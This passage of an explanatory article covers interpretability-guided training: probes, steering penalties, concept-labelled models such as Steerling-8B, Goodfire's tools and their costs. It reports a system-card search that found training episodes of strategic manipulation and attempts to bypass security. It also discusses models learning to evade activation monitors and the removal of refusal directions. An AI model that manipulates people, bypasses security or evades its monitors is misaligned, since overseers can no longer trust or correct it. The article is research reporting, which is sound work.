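| Each example | Keep it or drop it | Let a language model choose which lessons to keep | Proposed |
| After training | Test the behaviour, and retrain if it fails | Run the same tests, and check the monitors with a separate set of tools | Partly demonstrated |

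The tutor would be harder to correct than it appears from the table. Bhalla and colleagues' predictions were less accurate for learned behaviors tied to a particular kind of prompt, and praise after a wrong answer is one of those behaviors. Their method also compared chosen answers with rejected ones, but tutoring transcripts have no rejected answers.

The company would still want the model to praise pupils who answer correctly, so the intervention would have to act only when the pupil is wrong. Fel and colleagues applied a conditional penalty like this to image classifiers, using a feature for the context to switch it on. To do the same, the company would need one reliable direction for praise and another for a pupil's mistake.

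Researchers have demonstrated parts of the adjustment during training, such as re-estimating a concept direction or rebalancing rewards, but Barez and colleagues found no full loop running at scale. Both cycles still need the final evaluation, though the company's models will fail it less often if the internal tools work well.

### Bereska's objection

Goodfire presents this programme as a step from guesswork to engineering. Leonard Bereska, who has published on mechanistic interpretability, objected in MIT Technology Review's coverage of the launch that the programme adds precision to alchemy. A developer might change exactly one neuron and still lack a theory to predict what the change will do in a new situation.

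Several results support him. The shuffle penalty worked best at an intermediate layer of the bird classifier but failed on sycophancy. Preventative steering against hallucination failed in Qwen2.5-7B even though the gradient measurements suggested it should work. In both cases, researchers learned what worked by trying it, as developers do now with datasets and learning rates.

Other results look more like engineering. Bhalla and colleagues used their audit to predict correctly that a dataset would weaken refusals, and the linear theory of reliance penalties shows in advance when a small penalty is enough. Bereska's description fits the field as a whole better than it fits these cases. It would no longer apply if developers could regularly predict an edit's effects, including side effects, on a model they had not used to develop the method.

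Balsam describes the field similarly. He compares a neural network to an old codebase and says that researchers have got much further in reading it than in reorganising it. Most of Goodfire's own research effort goes into reading models, and a small part goes into steering their training. His best example of reorganisation is a language model that lost its German but kept its Dutch after Goodfire divided its parameters into components and trained only certain ones.

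### Where the cost lies

Running a probe takes almost no extra compute because the model already computes the activations. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, *Constitutional Classifiers++* and a related paper on production-ready probes use this to detect misuse with less compute, whereas a second language model of comparable size could double the compute needed to answer each query. Most of the work in an internal edit is finding the target and checking the result.

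Whether an edit saves money depends on how many training runs it replaces. Suppose a fine-tuning run costs $10,000. A developer who corrects a fault by changing the data needs four attempts, then repeats the successful one twice with new random seeds, for a total of $60,000. An internal penalty makes each run 10% more expensive, and building and testing the direction costs $5,000. The developer tries three strengths and repeats the best one twice:

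5 × $11,000 + $5,000 = $60,000

In this example the edit saves nothing. If the developer can choose the strength on a model that costs a tenth as much to train, the total falls:

3 × $1,100 + 3 × $11,000 + $5,000 = $41,300

The saving therefore depends on whether a strength chosen on a small model also works on a large one. The saving would disappear if the first direction proved wrong and the developer had to start again. Labelling can cost far more than in this example when the fault is rare, as with the weakened refusals in OLMo 2.

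Agents can do much of this work, but someone has to catch their mistakes. Balsam says that an agent can be brilliant at a problem and still miss a detail that invalidates the whole result. He expects skilled users to get more from the agents than unskilled ones for some time. A laboratory without an interpretability specialist could therefore run many more experiments with Silico, but might not recognise the bad ones. For example, an agent that chose an unsuitable control could report a direction that looks convincing but does not cause the behaviour.

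Organisations that own a model and understand its subject but have no interpretability team probably have the most to gain. A biology company with a protein model, for example, can often check an edit with a laboratory experiment, which is more reliable than a language-model judge. Goodfire offers grants for researchers in the life sciences and AI safety, and charged everyone half price for the first two months. Developers of closed models already have the weights and interpretability staff, so a subscription would change less for them.

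Cheaper tools also help people who want to remove safeguards. Balsam would allow a Silico user to remove the refusal direction from a small open model, but not from a model with several trillion parameters. Goodfire enforces its limits with activation monitors and language-model judges, among other methods. Balsam thinks deciding where to set the limits is harder than building the monitors.

### Building the concepts in from the start

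A developer could avoid searching for a direction by training a model that has labelled directions from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model, Steerling-8B, built by Guide Labs. It is a diffusion language model with about 8 billion parameters, and it learns by filling in hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one.

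The labels come from a system called Atlas, which collected hundreds of millions of free-form tags from millions of documents and merged them into more than 33,000 concepts. A trained annotator then labeled over a trillion tokens of text with these concepts. During pretraining, the model learns to predict both the concepts and the hidden tokens.

The concepts sit in a module just before the model's final step, which turns activations into a score for each possible token. That step is linear, so the score is exactly the sum of the contributions from each concept and an unlabeled remainder. Suppose the word "matey" scores 2.8, with 2.0 from a pirate concept, 0.5 from other concepts and 0.3 from the remainder. Setting the pirate concept to zero lowers the score to exactly 0.8. With a sparse autoencoder, the sum would only approximate the model's activations.

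Switching off the labelled concept is not guaranteed to remove all pirate speech, because the remainder may also carry some of it. Madsen and colleagues report that larger training runs relied more on the labelled concepts and less on the remainder. If that trend continues, this problem should shrink with scale. The decomposition also covers only the last step, so it does not explain how the earlier layers determined that the pirate concept was present.

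The usual worry is that such designs make the model less capable. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10% of the scores of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. It trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, then on another 150 billion with more code and mathematics. The concept module takes up 4% of its parameters, and Madsen and colleagues calculate that this share would fall below 1% in frontier models.

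That comparison cannot isolate how much the concepts reduce performance, because the models also differ in data and compute. The scaling experiments are more informative. The researchers trained models with and without the concept module, in both diffusion and ordinary next-token versions, over a thousandfold range of compute. The module reduced performance by a small amount that stayed the same as compute increased. But even the largest runs used far less compute than a frontier training run, and Guide Labs has a commercial interest in the result.

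A developer cannot add these guarantees to a finished model without training again. The developer also has to choose the concepts before pretraining, possibly before anyone knows which ones will matter. A tendency to exploit one particular testing program is harder to anticipate than formality or pirate speech, and correcting it could require the same search as in an ordinary model. If a relevant label exists, the developer can diagnose an answer, look up similar training data and adjust the concept without retraining.

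### What frontier developers have disclosed

The clearest use of internal signals by frontier developers is in guardrails for finished models, which don't change the models' weights. Balsam told The Cognitive Revolution that nearly all of these developers use probes as guardrails, and that Anthropic, for example, uses them to decide when to pass a request from a more capable model to a less capable one. He was speaking as an outsider and thought OpenAI might be an exception, but Help Net Security has reported that OpenAI's monitors also read activations. Goodfire's own production work includes a similar use. AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools* lists a talk by Goodfire's Mark Bissell that covered detecting personal information in several languages for the Japanese company Rakuten.

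Developers also use a model's internal activity to inspect its training. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, describes an automated search for reinforcement learning transcripts in which a feature was unusually active. The search found episodes of strategic manipulation and attempts to bypass security. In one episode, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while the model proposed emptying files instead of deleting them.

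Flagging a transcript does not change the reward or the gradient, but it can still influence training if someone reads the transcript and fixes the task that encouraged the behaviour. This slow feedback through people puts much less pressure on the model to evade the monitor than a penalty at every step would. A developer who says it "uses interpretability in training" could mean either approach, so outsiders need to know whether the signal goes to a person or to the optimiser.

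*Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes experiments of the second kind. The team released sparse autoencoders for every layer of seven Qwen models and used their features in two forms of post-training. One problem was code-switching, in which a model answering in English suddenly continues in Chinese. During supervised fine-tuning, the team added a loss term that suppresses features for the unwanted language.

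A penalty on the directions a model uses to represent Chinese could teach it to represent Chinese along other directions, but anyone can check whether the model still mixes Chinese into its English answers by counting the Chinese characters in them after training.

The second experiment used features to help create text instead of scoring it. Language models sometimes repeat themselves endlessly, but this may happen too rarely during reinforcement learning for the model to learn to avoid it. The Qwen team steered the model towards repetition to produce more bad examples for training to discourage. Because the feature doesn't score the text, the model would gain little from hiding it, provided that the reward depends on the text. These experiments are not evidence that Alibaba trained its released models this way.

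Balsam says that Goodfire has applied reward shaping to models with up to a trillion parameters. That would be far larger than the models in its published experiments, but the interview includes no results that others could check. He also advises against using current techniques on properties that are critical to alignment, because he does not know whether they would prevent deception when the rest of training strongly rewards it. He would rather researchers study such training closely than ban it, partly because future models may keep learning after release, and he thinks monitoring alone would then not be enough.
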